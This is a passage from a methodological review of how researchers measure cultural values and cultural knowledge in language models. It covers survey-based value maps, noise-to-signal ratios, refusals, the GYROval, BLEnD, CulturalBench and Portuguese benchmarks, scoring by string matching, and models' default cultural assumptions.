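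Not all of these changes are trivial. A career coach might reasonably like a bolder letter than a hiring manager would, and people also judge things differently when they compare them side by side. Reversing the options shows instability more clearly.

To test the second assumption, the researchers had each model answer Hofstede's questions on behalf of 13 countries, 65 in all. They grouped the countries using all six dimensions, then regrouped them using every smaller set of dimensions, and measured how well the groupings agreed. With only one or two dimensions, agreement was close to what random grouping would produce. It rose above 0.8, where 1 is perfect, only when the smaller set included most of the six. Some rise is inevitable, since five of the six dimensions contain most of the information. The low agreement with one or two dimensions is more useful, and it also held for human survey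 scores. It suggests that the two dimensions in the Cultural Probe Dataset indicate little about where a model would fall on the other four.

Steering the models towards a particular country gave the worst results. Khan and colleagues asked the models to answer the 180 opinion questions as people from each of the 15 countries. With a prompt adapted from earlier work by AlKhamissi and colleagues, the average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. They then used software to improve the prompt, training it on half of the questions and their human answers. The ratio fell to 1.94, so a random other country was still, on average, a better guide to a country's opinions than a model told to imitate it. Rounding may explain part of the remaining gap, because a model must choose one point on a scale while a national average can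 fall between two, but its effect is far too small to explain a ratio of 6.

This seems at odds with the map, where naming the country helped for most countries. But Tao and colleagues compressed ten answers into two scores, which hides errors that cancel out, and they compared the model's distance only with its own distance before the country was named. Khan and colleagues set a much harder standard by comparing the model's distance with the distances between real countries, over many more questions.

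The paper by Khan and colleagues ends with a case about nationality rather than culture. An earlier study had forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and found that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries and found similar inequalities on a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added one, GPT-4o chose it every time. They take this as a sign that the inequality came from the question. The neutral option may instead let a model avoid showing a leaning that would matter when it has to choose. The experiment can't show which reading is right, but an auditor who reported only one of the two scales would give a very incomplete account.

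### Measuring noise against signal

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) divides the instability that Khan and colleagues treated as one problem into parts that an auditor can measure. Nguyen and Ahmad asked 12 models the cultural map's ten questions. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B, three sizes of the Chinese model Qwen2.5, and AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic. Most of the others are small models that anyone can download, so the results only partly describe today's leading systems.

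Each model answered every question under 30 carrier prompts. These used the ten phrases from Tao and colleagues in three tones. The standard tone repeated the original wording, a friendly one added phrases such as "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", and one that the researchers call combative told the model to answer "directly and decisively". Separately, each model answered the standard version ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that start off a model's chance choices. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio, or NSR:

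NSR = (seed noise + prompt noise) / spread between models

Seed noise is the standard deviation of a model's answers to a question over the ten seeds, and prompt noise is the standard deviation over the 30 prompts. The spread between models is the standard deviation of all the models' average answers to that question. When the ratio of noise to spread is above 1, an auditor can learn little from a single answer about how the model differs from the others.

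Suppose a model rates the importance of God from 1 to 10, with a seed noise of 0.4 and a prompt noise of 0.9, and the models' averages have a standard deviation of 1.1. Adding the two noises gives 1.3, and dividing by 1.1 gives a ratio of 1.18, so the answer fails. But independent sources of noise don't normally add up like this, because they sometimes offset each other. The usual formula takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 0.98. Dividing that by 1.1 gives 0.90, so the same answer passes.

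Nguyen and Ahmad know about this alternative and call their sum a conservative upper bound. It is conservative for establishing that an answer is reliable, but it favours their own claim that many answers are unreliable. They found a ratio above 1 in 49 of 117 valid pairs of model and question, or 42 per cent. Recombining their published figures by the usual formula still leaves about 37 pairs above 1, or just under a third.

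The denominator matters more because it measures how much the models differ from each other, not how much human cultures differ, although Nguyen and Ahmad call it the cultural signal. If the auditor in the invented case replaced the panel with closely related models whose averages had a standard deviation of 0.5, the ratio would rise from 1.18 to 2.6, even though the first model's answers hadn't changed. If every model rated the importance of God at about 2, the ratio would be very large, yet the auditor could still say with confidence that all of them differ from a country where the average is 9. The ratio suits an auditor who wants to rank models, but one who wants to know which country a model resembles would have to divide by the spread between countries.

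The ratio also describes a single answer. Averaging over many prompts gives a steadier figure than the ratio suggests, and Tao and colleagues averaged over ten. But averaging can't remove an influence that all the prompts share, and tone may be one. When Nguyen and Ahmad switched from the standard tone to another, Mistral-7B moved by as much as 2.41 map units, while Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone pushed models towards self-expression and secular values. The original map used ten synonyms in one tone, which wouldn't reveal this shift.

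The researchers note that a shift of 2.4 units is comparable to the distance between some countries, but it probably isn't the same length as 2.4 units on the earlier map. Tao and colleagues calculated their axes from individuals' answers, whereas Nguyen and Ahmad used the averages of 88 countries. Country averages vary much less than individuals' answers, so a model that gives extreme answers will land further out on Nguyen and Ahmad's map. That may be why GPT-4o-mini is at 6.05 on the horizontal axis.

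Reliability did not increase with model size or price. GPT-4o-mini had a median ratio of 0.00 because on most questions it gave the same answer to every prompt. GPT-4o had a median of 1.14 and failed on six of the ten questions. Double counting may account for part of GPT-4o's ratio, because the model ran at its normal temperature throughout and its answers to the 30 prompts already contain some seed noise. But the same was true of GPT-4o-mini. The researchers couldn't set a seed for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and recorded its seed noise as zero, which makes its ratios too low.

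A model with a low ratio can also give unstable answers. On the justifiability of homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a ratio of 0.57, yet 25 of the 29 alternative prompts produced a different answer from the first prompt. Its answers varied by about one point on a ten-point scale, while the models differed by more than two. This variation hardly matters for ranking the models, but a report that quoted Claude's exact answer would be misleading.

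Nguyen and Ahmad say that the Western lean found in earlier studies holds despite all this. All ten models that they could place fell on the self-expression side of the map, and their average position was only 0.39 units from the one taken from Tao and colleagues. The lean towards self-expression is convincing, but the match between averages is less so, because individual models ranged from 0.88 to 6.05 on the horizontal axis and from −1.72 to 3.96 on the vertical axis. Some were clearly traditional and others extremely secular, so they are hard to describe as a cluster near Protestant Europe.

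### Refusals as missing data

Only ten of the twelve models could be placed on the map, which requires answers to all ten questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave no usable answer on homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B gave none on national pride.

The obvious ways to handle such a gap are poor. Recording a refusal as an answer that never varies would give the model a perfect score for reliability, so Nguyen and Ahmad leave the ratio undefined instead. Filling in the middle of the scale invents a moderate opinion. When they did this for AceGPT, purely as an illustration, the model landed near East Asian and Eastern European countries, with no Arab country nearby. Leaving the question out is also a problem because refusals are not random and are most common on some of the questions that best separate cultures. Tao and colleagues had already met a mild form of this problem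 when they lost Libya from one comparison because GPT-3.5-turbo, answering as a Libyan, wouldn't rate homosexuality.

Nguyen and Ahmad attribute the refusals to safety training, which teaches models to avoid contested topics. This explanation fits Llama well but AceGPT less well. With 24 of the 30 prompts, AceGPT also failed to give a usable answer when asked how happy it was, which is hardly a contested topic. The study counts any reply without a readable answer as a refusal, so some of AceGPT's refusals may be failures to follow the answer format. Refusal can also depend on chance. At a higher temperature, Llama rated homosexuality in three of ten runs, and AceGPT answered the question on national pride in five.

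When a model refuses only some prompts, it still gets a score, so the refusals are harder to spot than when the result is blank. The worst ratio in the study, 5.56, is for AceGPT on abortion and is based on nine answers from the 30 prompts and five from the ten seeds. The same model shows no prompt noise on the importance of God, but it answered only four of the 30 prompts. Auditors can show readers this by publishing the number of usable answers beside each score.

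Rewording a question to avoid a refusal can worsen the results. To get answers from AceGPT, Nguyen and Ahmad first replaced the survey's "How important is God" with "the role of God". The reworded question had a median ratio of 1.45 across the models, the worst of the ten questions. When they restored the original wording, the ratio fell to 0.95. They conclude that auditors should keep a survey's own wording, because that is the wording people answered.

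They also advise auditors to drop any question with a ratio above 1 before interpreting a model's values. This would remove a median of four questions out of ten and make the remaining scores steadier. But the questions removed would differ between models, so the models' scores would no longer be based on the same test.

### A ranking instead of a position

An auditor could accept that exact positions are unreliable and check only whether the order of the models holds. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, September 2026) takes this approach. Each of its 224 probes describes a situation and two acceptable ways to act, and the model picks one. The set includes no questions about the model's own opinions. Half of the probes offer a choice between obedient and emancipative actions, and the other half between sacred and secular ones, which roughly follows the two axes of the cultural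 map. A model's score is the share of its answers that are emancipative or secular.

The main improvement is that the probes cover every combination of seven themes (such as family and work), four roles, and eight narrower values (such as equality and scepticism). In the four roles, the model advises someone, acts as their agent, chooses on their behalf, or judges what another person has done. Every theme appears equally often in every role, so an auditor can vary the theme or the role while holding the other constant. Each axis also has 112 probes instead of a handful of survey questions. If noise is independent across answers, averaging 112 answers cuts it to about a tenth of its level in a single answer, while averaging ten cuts it only to about a third.

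The team tested 20 models in English at a temperature of zero, then tested 11 of them again in Russian and at their makers' recommended temperature. Most models answered each probe 30 times, but the repeats were nearly identical, so the team treated each probe as one observation. Counting thousands of nearly identical answers as independent evidence would have made the results look far more certain than they are.

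To compare rankings, it used Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when the models rank in the same order under every condition. Random rankings also produce some agreement, especially with only two conditions, so the last column gives the value that random rankings exceed 5 per cent of the time.

| What changed | Conditions | W, obedient–emancipative | W, sacred–secular | Chance threshold |
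|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Theme | 7 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Language | 2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Temperature | 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.76 |

Every figure is above chance, and language made less difference than one might expect. In an earlier study with short questions based on Hofstede's dimensions, the same group found that changing the language often shifted the answers more than changing the model did. Didenko and colleagues attribute the improvement to the fuller scenarios, but this is a guess because they also changed the theory and the panel.

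The models' ranking is stable across roles only at the top and bottom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, while T-Lite, a Russian model, ranged from 4th to 19th on the emancipative axis. Scores also varied with the role. Models chose the emancipative or secular option 80 per cent of the time when they judged someone else's behaviour and 57 per cent when they acted as an agent. The gap between a model's highest and lowest role scores on the emancipative axis was 0.07 for DeepSeek v3.2 but 0.46 for GigaChat 2 Max. A statement such as "this model is 70 per cent emancipative" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the mix of roles and themes behind it.

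GYROval used a single prompt template throughout, so it does not answer Nguyen and Ahmad's objection about tone. It also has no human answers, so it can't show whether a model's answers resemble those of any country. Its design has a further fault that could produce a stable ranking by itself. The two options always appeared in the same order, and among the 141 probes that an automated check could classify, the emancipative or secular option came second in 129. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore score high on both axes, in every role, theme and language. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 did favour one position, choosing it up to 92 per cent of the time. Their own pilot found no substantial effect of order, but they no longer have the details of its size or its models. This tendency can't explain all the results, since the same models changed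 their answers a good deal from role to role, but it could account for some of the differences between models.

The team trained classifiers to predict a model's choice from its internal activity in four open models. The classifiers beat simple guessing on both axes, and altering the activity in the direction the team had found flipped between 50 and 100 per cent of choices. The researchers see this as strong support for their claim that the test measures values. But if the emancipative option is nearly always the second one, a classifier may have learned to detect the option's position instead of its value. Didenko and colleagues plan to rerun some of the models with the options in both orders, which would separate the two explanations.

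## Questions with a correct answer

When a question has a gold answer, an auditor can find that a model is wrong, not just that it leans one way. But no official record lists, for example, what Ethiopian children eat as a snack, so someone has to supply the answer. Two prominent sets, BLEnD and CulturalBench, drew their answers from local people, though in quite different ways. Researchers in Portugal have since criticised both sets and built a rival one.

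### The same questions in sixteen places

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) was built to test knowledge too ordinary for Wikipedia, such as what people usually have in their backyards. At least two native speakers from each of 16 countries and regions wrote 10 to 15 questions on each of six topics: food, sport, family, education, work, and holidays and leisure. The team told them to avoid stereotypes. It then removed duplicates and questions that could apply to only one country, which left 500 templates such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" The team put each place's name into every template, and native speakers translated the results, producing 15,000 short-answer questions in 13 languages.

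Five people from each place answered every question, giving up to three short answers each. They could also say that a question didn't apply to their culture. A model's answer is marked correct if it matches any of theirs, so a question about snacks can have half a dozen accepted answers. On average, 3.16 of the five people gave the most common answer. This average is the closest BLEnD comes to a human baseline, but it doesn't measure how often a sixth local person would match one of the first five, so a model's score of 60 per cent is hard to judge.

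BLEnD also has 37,557 multiple-choice questions, all in English. The correct option is the most popular local answer, and the wrong options are answers that people elsewhere gave to the same question. The questions test whether a model can tell, for example, an Ethiopian snack from a Greek one. This format also brings back the majority rule that AlKhamissi and colleagues criticised.

The 16 models the team tested in 2024 averaged 79.22 per cent on short-answer questions about the United States in English, and 12.18 per cent on those about Ethiopia in Amharic. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended BLEnD to 33 combinations of language and place for a competition. On the new combinations, GPT-4.1 averaged 59.5 per cent on short answers, with scores ranging from 31.2 per cent for Morocco in Arabic to 85.2 per cent for Singapore in English. The top-ranked team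 also averaged 59.5 per cent, using a system that looked up cultural information and passed it to GPT-5.2-chat.

On multiple choice, GPT-4.1 averaged 92.69 per cent and the best team 94.81, so that format is nearly solved, unlike the short answers. These figures leave out the combinations public since 2024. Some teams scored perfectly on those, and the organisers suspect that models had learned the published answers.

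### Five checkers for every question

Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *CulturalBench*, let the writers in each place choose their own subjects. A writer began with a habit from daily life, such as Singaporeans using a packet of tissues to reserve a seat. An AI helper turned it into a question with four options, which the writer edited and tried on a model. Five people from the same place then answered the question, ticking every option they thought correct, and the team kept it only if at least four agreed on an answer. Of more than 3,000 questions, 1,696 remained, all in English and covering 45 countries and regions.

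The writers used their freedom to focus on different topics. Over a third of the Italian questions are about food, and nearly a quarter of the Israeli ones are about religion. The drawback is that Italy's and Israel's scores come from different tests. The tests are also short, with only 30 to 60 questions for most places.

When CulturalBench appeared, OpenAI's o1 already scored almost as well as people on the multiple-choice version, called Easy, with 89.6 per cent against 92.4. Chiu and colleagues found that a model could beat random guessing without knowing much. They used software that measures how close two phrases are in meaning, and always picked the option closest to the country's name. This got 40.4 per cent right without using the question, whereas random guessing gets 25.

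They therefore made a Hard version, which presents each option separately and asks whether it is true or false. A model gets the point only if it judges all four options correctly. On this version, o1 scored 61.4 per cent and the weakest of the 29 models scored 28.7 per cent.

Some of that drop occurs because a model has to judge all four options correctly to get a question right. A model that judged 88.5 per cent of the single options correctly, with its errors scattered at random, would get all four right only about 61 per cent of the time. Splitting up the options also changes the meaning of some questions. One asks how Indonesians mostly get around by road and offers bicycles, motorcycles, cars and scooters. Motorcycles is the natural choice when all four are shown, but a model shown only "scooters" could reasonably answer "true".

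The human score, which the team reports as 92.4 per cent for both versions, may also be inflated. If it comes from the same five checkers, it was bound to be high, because the team kept only questions on which at least four of them agreed.

Later scores are hard to compare with these. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) reports 48.25 per cent on the Hard version for GPT-5 and 64.71 per cent for the small model Llama-3-8B. Chiu and colleagues got only 36.0 per cent from Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly newer model of the same size. The two papers probably scored the answers differently, so an auditor shouldn't conclude that GPT-5 knows less than o1.

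### Clichés, encyclopedias and giveaway names

Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* that most cultural test sets have too little discriminative power, the ability to separate models that differ in the quality being measured. If every model scores around 90 per cent, an auditor can't tell which one is most accurate about a culture.

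Branco and colleagues object that many of BLEnD's questions ask for a loose generalisation, and they think such questions slide towards a tourist's view of a country. One asks what young people in Spain usually drink at a nightclub, which different Spaniards will answer differently. One reply could be that BLEnD accepts several answers for this reason. There is also some evidence that BLEnD penalises clichés at least some of the time. In a review of answers it had marked wrong, 48 per cent of GPT-4's wrong answers about Ethiopia were judged stereotypical. For West Java, GPT-4 frequently answered food questions with seblak, a famous local dish.

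The complaint about generalisations is weaker against CulturalBench. Branco and colleagues point to its questions with several correct answers, such as which utensils Chinese people usually use. Models averaged 20.9 per cent on these questions in the Hard version, against 49.6 per cent on questions with one correct answer. But people's accuracy differed by only 6.1 points between the two types. A question that local people can answer and models can't is useful to an auditor, even if it asks for a generalisation.

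Swapping country names also produces absurd questions, including one about the main dish at Thanksgiving in China. These do less damage than they seem to, because BLEnD's scoring drops a question if three or more local people said it didn't apply, as Iranmanesh, Davoudi and colleagues explain in *TARAZ* (2026). A more serious problem is that BLEnD leaves out whatever is peculiar to one country, which many people would consider central to its culture. But asking the same questions everywhere lets BLEnD compare places directly. If a model does worse on Ethiopia than on Spain, the reason can't be that somebody chose more obscure subjects for Ethiopia.

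Branco and colleagues have a different complaint about sets that ask for encyclopedic facts, such as a country's geography or its Nobel laureates. They argue that every model should do well on these sets, because the facts are on the web and every developer trains on the web. They cite one set in Chinese and Spanish on which most of 11 models scored between 70 and 90 per cent.

But a fact can be on the web without a model having learned it. Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2024) tested models on *BertaQA*, a set of 4,756 trivia questions in Basque and English, each with three options. About half the questions concern the Basque Country, and the rest are of general interest. In English, GPT-4 Turbo scored 91.7 per cent on the general questions and 72.2 per cent on those about the Basque Country. The team then searched online for the answers to 50 Basque Country questions that GPT-4 Turbo and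 Claude 3 Opus had got wrong, and found roughly half of them quite easily.

A criticism specific to BertaQA is that local names reveal which culture a question is about. One question asks whether Julian Retegi, a champion of Basque pelota, was born in Areso, Eratsun or Eraso. His name identifies the culture but hardly helps a model choose among the three places.

The objection to names applies more strongly to BLEnD and CulturalBench, whose questions name the country or people they are about. Branco and colleagues point out that people at home in Madrid don't add "in Spain" when they ask a chatbot something. However, a question in English about how people greet their elders has no single correct answer unless it specifies a place. Leaving the country out tests which culture a model assumes by default, rather than what it knows about a named country.

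### Fifteen rules for a Portuguese set

To avoid these faults, Branco and colleagues drew up 15 rules, in three groups, for question writers. They used the rules to build Tuguesice-PT, a set of 327 questions in European Portuguese, which they keep off the open web. Nine students aged 19 to 25 wrote the questions, and a separate team checked them.

| Group of rules | What the rules ask for | Accepted | Rejected |
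|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | A short factual question with one short answer | "What is the capital of stone soup?" | "What are the main tourist attractions in our country?" |
| Inside view | Something specific to Portugal that anyone who grew up there would know | "Who was the first king?" | "Who was the founder of Diário de Notícias?" |
| Discriminative power | A natural question that doesn't name Portugal, that chatbots preferably get wrong, and that has a different answer in other Portuguese-speaking countries | "In what year did the republican revolution take place?" | "Which Portuguese city is known as the 'Venice of Portugal'?" |

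The rules don't define culture, so the writers had to decide for themselves what belonged to it rather than follow a list of topics drawn up by outsiders.

Requiring one factual answer excludes the nightclub question, but it also excludes questions about most of what people do at home, at work and at meals. A question about whether guests should finish their food would probably fail this requirement. Many of the accepted examples are about kings, ministers and dates, which can be looked up in an encyclopedia. The stone soup example is an exception. The clearest difference from the encyclopedic sets is that the questions in Tuguesice-PT don't name the country they are about.

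### Knowing about Portugal or assuming it

For comparison, Branco and colleagues created BLEnD-PT by translating 232 BLEnD questions, adapting them to Portugal and writing the answers. They tested seven models on both sets. Gervásio 8B and 70B are versions of Meta's Llama with extra training for European Portuguese, and Sabiá 7B has extra training for Brazilian Portuguese. Each model answered every question twice, once with the question alone and once after being told to answer as a person born and raised in Portugal and to assume that the question was about that country. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

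| Model | Tuguesice-PT, question only | Tuguesice-PT, told to assume Portugal | BLEnD-PT, question only | BLEnD-PT, told to assume Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.78 | 77.68 | 55.17 | 54.74 |
| Gervásio 70B | 39.76 | 60.86 | 51.72 | 53.45 |
| Llama 70B | 25.69 | 63.30 | 50.00 | 51.29 |
| Mistral 24B | 15.60 | 57.19 | 43.97 | 46.98 |
| Gervásio 8B | 11.31 | 38.53 | 41.81 | 42.67 |
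| Llama 8B | 9.79 | 40.37 | 40.52 | 43.97 |
| Sabiá 7B | 7.95 | 27.83 | 19.83 | 31.03 |

When prompted with only the question, Gervásio 70B beat the Llama model it is based on by 14.07 points on Tuguesice-PT but by only 1.72 on BLEnD-PT. Branco and colleagues conclude that their rules produce question sets that better distinguish specialised models from general ones. The lead on Tuguesice-PT is 46 questions out of 327, far more than chance would produce. With 232 questions, BLEnD-PT is too small to give a firm result, since a measured lead of 1.72 points is compatible with a true lead of about ten.

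At 8B, the advantage of Tuguesice-PT over BLEnD-PT almost disappears. Gervásio led Llama by 1.52 points (five questions) on Tuguesice-PT and by 1.29 points (three questions) on BLEnD-PT. The claim that Tuguesice-PT better separates specialised from general models therefore rests on one other pair of models.

In the other half of the experiment, where the instruction told the models to assume Portugal, the general Llama models scored slightly higher than the Gervásio models at both sizes. Those gaps are small enough to be chance, but they provide no evidence that Gervásio knows more about Portugal. At 70B, its extra training seems mainly to have made it more likely to assume that a question in Portuguese is about Portugal.

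Gemini is an even clearer case. Its score on Tuguesice-PT more than doubled, from 35.78 to 77.68 per cent, so it could already produce many of the answers but did not apply them to Portugal unprompted. This is useful to know, especially for a company that wants to launch a chatbot in Lisbon, but it is a finding about Gemini's default culture. Brazilian and Portuguese users who ask when the republic began want different years, and a model that answers for Brazil may still be able to answer for Portugal.

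Gemini's score on BLEnD-PT stayed near 55 per cent. Branco and colleagues take this as a sign that sets like BLEnD conceal a model's poor alignment with a culture. A simpler explanation is that questions made in BLEnD's way already name the country, so the instruction added no information. Gemini may have scored only 55 per cent because it lacks the knowledge, but the scoring may also have been stricter than BLEnD's. Branco and colleagues looked for a gold answer that their own team had supplied, whereas BLEnD accepts any answer that one of five local people gave.

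BertaQA also includes models with extra training. When Etxaniz and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B further on Basque text, its score on questions about Basque culture, asked in English, rose from 49.15 to 62.61 per cent. The 13B model gained 13 points and the 7B model 6. BertaQA thus separated the specialised models from the general ones at all three sizes, despite its local names and multiple-choice format.

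The general questions also act as a control. Across the models that Etxaniz and colleagues tested, scores on Basque and general questions rose together, with a correlation of 0.844, so a high Basque score might only mean that a model is good at trivia. But extra training in Basque lowered the 70B model's general score by 4 points while raising its Basque score by 13, which is good evidence that the Basque questions measure something other than general trivia knowledge. Tuguesice-PT has no such control.

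In both studies, the research group that created the test had also built the specialised models. The group may have applied the same idea of what matters in a culture when writing the questions and when training the models, though this doesn't make the results wrong. A Portuguese model from another laboratory would be a fairer test of the 15 rules.

### Choosing questions that models get wrong

One of the rules for Tuguesice-PT is that ChatGPT and similar models should ideally answer incorrectly. Under this rule, a question about the athlete known as the "black panther" fails and one about the first parliamentary elections after the dictatorship passes. Branco and colleagues note that the highest score without the instruction is 39.76 per cent, against 55.17 on BLEnD-PT, and take this as evidence that their set will remain useful for longer. But if writers prefer questions that chatbots get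 wrong, we should expect low scores whatever the questions measure.

Selection can also make one model look better than another when they are equally accurate. Suppose two models each answer half of 1,000 questions correctly, with no connection between which questions each gets right. If a writer keeps only the 500 questions that one model gets wrong, that model will score zero on the finished set and the other about 50 per cent, although both scored 50 per cent on the full 1,000.

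The effect on Tuguesice-PT is probably much weaker, because the rule doesn't single out Llama and is only a preference. Branco and colleagues don't report how many of the 327 questions chatbots had failed. But if a writer tests a question that doesn't mention Portugal, a general chatbot may fail it just because it assumes another country. The rule would then favour questions on which a specialised model has an advantage and an instruction to assume Portugal helps most.

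CulturalBench has a milder version of the same problem. Its platform, which used OpenAI's models, encouraged writers to revise their questions to make them harder. o1 and GPT-4o still came top on the finished set, so the process may have lowered OpenAI's scores but didn't push its models below their rivals. Chiu and colleagues also had people check every question afterwards, which removes many questions that models fail only because the questions are bad.

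An auditor could reduce this problem by selecting questions with one group of models and reporting scores only for others. Keeping a random sample of the questions that models answered correctly would also help show how much of a low score comes from the selection. Low scores don't mean that a set discriminates well between models. If every model scores 10 per cent, the set separates them no better than one on which they all score 90 per cent.

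### What string matching misses

The short-answer scores above come from string matching. Branco and colleagues count an answer as correct if it contains the gold answer, ignoring capital letters. If the gold answer to the question about Portugal's first king were "Afonso Henriques", this method would mark "Afonso I" wrong, even though it names the same man, and would mark "the father of Afonso Henriques" correct.

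BLEnD's scoring reduces words to their basic forms and removes accents in some languages before looking for an exact match, but it still misses many correct answers that are written differently. In Persian, for example, the formal and informal spellings of "bread" differ by a letter, and writers use several sets of numerals. Iranmanesh and colleagues rescored answers to BLEnD's Persian questions with a looser rule, which standardises spelling and numbers and then accepts an answer if software rates its meaning as close enough to a gold answer. GPT-5's score rose from 73.2 to 85.8 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 79.4 to 85.8, which erased Claude's lead.

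Ousidhoum and colleagues kept exact matching for their competition although they knew it tends to make scores too low. One team had found that people rated its Persian answers 18 percentage points higher than the software did. They refused to match by meaning because two answers can be close in meaning and still differ in the way that matters. If people in a country have cake or bread for breakfast, "a croissant" is wrong, but software might well rate it as similar, which would make the score too high.

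The errors are also more common in languages with many word endings or several accepted spellings, because a correct answer can differ from the gold string in more ways. Part of the score gap between English and these languages may therefore come from the scoring method rather than the model's knowledge of each culture.

A judge model could score the answers instead, but it also makes mistakes. When Iranmanesh and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge, it gave GPT-5's answers 71.9 per cent, lower than their score under exact matching. It must therefore have rejected at least a few answers that matched a gold answer. It gave Claude 81.6 per cent, which widened Claude's lead to 9.7 points. In the team's check, the looser matching rule agreed with human ratings better than the judge did.

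*MSQA* (2026) is a set of 1,064 questions that native speakers wrote in their own languages. Its judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checks whether an answer contains the gold answer or something factually equivalent, rather than rating its quality. This leaves less room for the judge's preferences to affect the scores, although Gemini models are among the 21 it scores.

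## Open text prompts that name no culture

Gemini's score on the Portuguese questions more than doubled once the prompt told it to assume Portugal. Knowing what people in Lisbon eat for dinner is a different ability from setting a dinner there when the prompt doesn't name a place. Questions with a gold answer mostly test knowledge, while open prompts test which setting the model chooses. If a model sets all 500 of its dinner stories in Osaka, it has a strong default even if every detail about the food is accurate.

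### A free choice of country

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, put 1,320 questions to eight models in 24 languages. The models included GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5.1 drafted the questions, which cover 66 subtopics from table manners to legal traditions, and the team removed any that hinted at a place. They then told each model to choose the place itself. This differs somewhat from ordinary chatbot use, because someone who asks for a dinner story hasn't asked for a country, and a model told to pick one may pick a more striking example than it otherwise would.

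GPT-4o-mini then listed up to five countries for each answer. The team tried three versions of the instructions: list only places the answer mentions, infer a place if necessary, or mostly stick to explicit mentions but allow an obvious inference. With the last version, the model was right for 98 per cent of 264 answers that the team checked by hand. Those answers were in English, Spanish, Catalan and Basque, so the check is weak evidence of the model's accuracy in Amharic or Hausa.

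On average, 66 per cent of answers referred to a country where the prompt's language is official. The table shows seven of the languages, each with 10,560 answers.

| Language | Answers about a country where it is official | Mentions of Japan | Mentions of the United States | Answers with no country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31% | 2,893 | 2,028 | 2% |
| Chinese | 48% | 2,064 | 1,460 | 2% |
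| Russian | 36% | 1,423 | 657 | 2% |
| Spanish | 66% | 843 | 588 | 1% |
| Korean | 59% | 1,064 | 1,308 | 15% |
| Hindi | 70% | 94 | 104 | 16% |
| Hausa | 51% | 30 | 99 | 31% |

The researchers excluded each language's own countries from the count. Japan then had the most mentions, averaging 577 per language, followed by the United States at 414 and India at 197. Even in English, Japan had more mentions than the United States.

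"All LLMs" and "obsessed" are too strong, though. Japan led in five of the eight models, the United States led in two, and they tied in one. Each country led in 11 of the 22 languages that are official in neither. Japan's higher average comes mainly from languages with a lot of text on the web, such as Chinese and Russian. In Hindi, the models hardly mentioned either country.

### The training stage

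To find out where the preference comes from, the team used only the English questions to compare eight open models before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. Mentions of Japan rose in every model, and the average rose from 148 to 341.

In the counts by Fernandez de Landa and colleagues, mentions of the United States rose after this training in four models and fell in the other four, including all three sizes of Qwen2.5. The counts therefore don't support their general claim that the training sharply increased references to the United States as well. The versions without this training also failed to name a usable country far more often (243 times on average, against 13). Among the answers that did name one, the United States' share fell from about 28 per cent to 26 after training, while Japan's rose from 14 to 26.

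Four OLMo models can be studied more closely because their developers also released intermediate versions. The largest jump came with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on example prompts paired with good answers. In OLMo-3-7B, mentions of Japan rose from 35 to 395 at this stage, then to 478 after the remaining training. In OLMo-2-7B, the main increase was instead in mentions of the United States, from 97 to 520. The example answers could plausibly explain the difference, but nobody has yet counted the countries in them.

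The comparison is weakened by a difference in prompts. Models without instruction training tend to continue a text rather than answer it, so the team gave them a prompt with sample answers, two of which named a country, and discarded replies that repeated those countries. When the team gave the same prompt to three of the trained OLMo models, Japan and the United States remained prominent, so the change of prompt probably isn't the main reason the results differ.

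### Four breakfasts

Other ways of measuring the default give other countries. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) matched each response to the country it most resembled, which was the United States for 33.1 per cent of responses and the United Kingdom for 26.9 per cent. A response can resemble an American one without mentioning America, whereas the Japan study mostly counted places that the model named. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) asked models to rate 150 everyday situations without naming a society. The ratings resembled those that the same models gave for the United States, which may differ from what Americans think.

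In *DiSCo*, Arora, Saraogi and colleagues (2026) had the model choose from fixed answers, so it couldn't name a place itself. They started with 393 BLEnD questions about food, family and leisure, used a language model to rewrite each one without its country, and kept 304. Each question has four options, each from a different culture in a set of 12, and the model doesn't see which culture an option comes from. For example, "What do people usually have for breakfast?" offers eggs (United States), porridge (West Java), soy milk (China) and toast (United Kingdom).

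Removing the country from a question can also remove its meaning. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) removed the country from CulturalBench questions, and one of the resulting questions asks which style of festival is appropriate "for expressing the collective cultural identity". It's hard to know what a good answer would be. Another set in the same paper includes the question "Around here, what is the most common alcoholic drink?", with rakı and whiskey as options. The phrase "Around here" shows that the answer depends on a place without naming it.

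Arora and colleagues tested six models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, and rotated the options so that a preference for a particular answer letter wouldn't be counted as a preference for a culture. For each culture, they divided the number of times a model picked that culture's option by the number of times the option appeared, then scaled the results to add up to 100 per cent. An even split would give each culture 8.3 per cent. The United Kingdom got 18.2 per cent and the United States 17.0, while Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria got 3.0 each.

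I would not read the 18.2 per cent as a preference for Britain.

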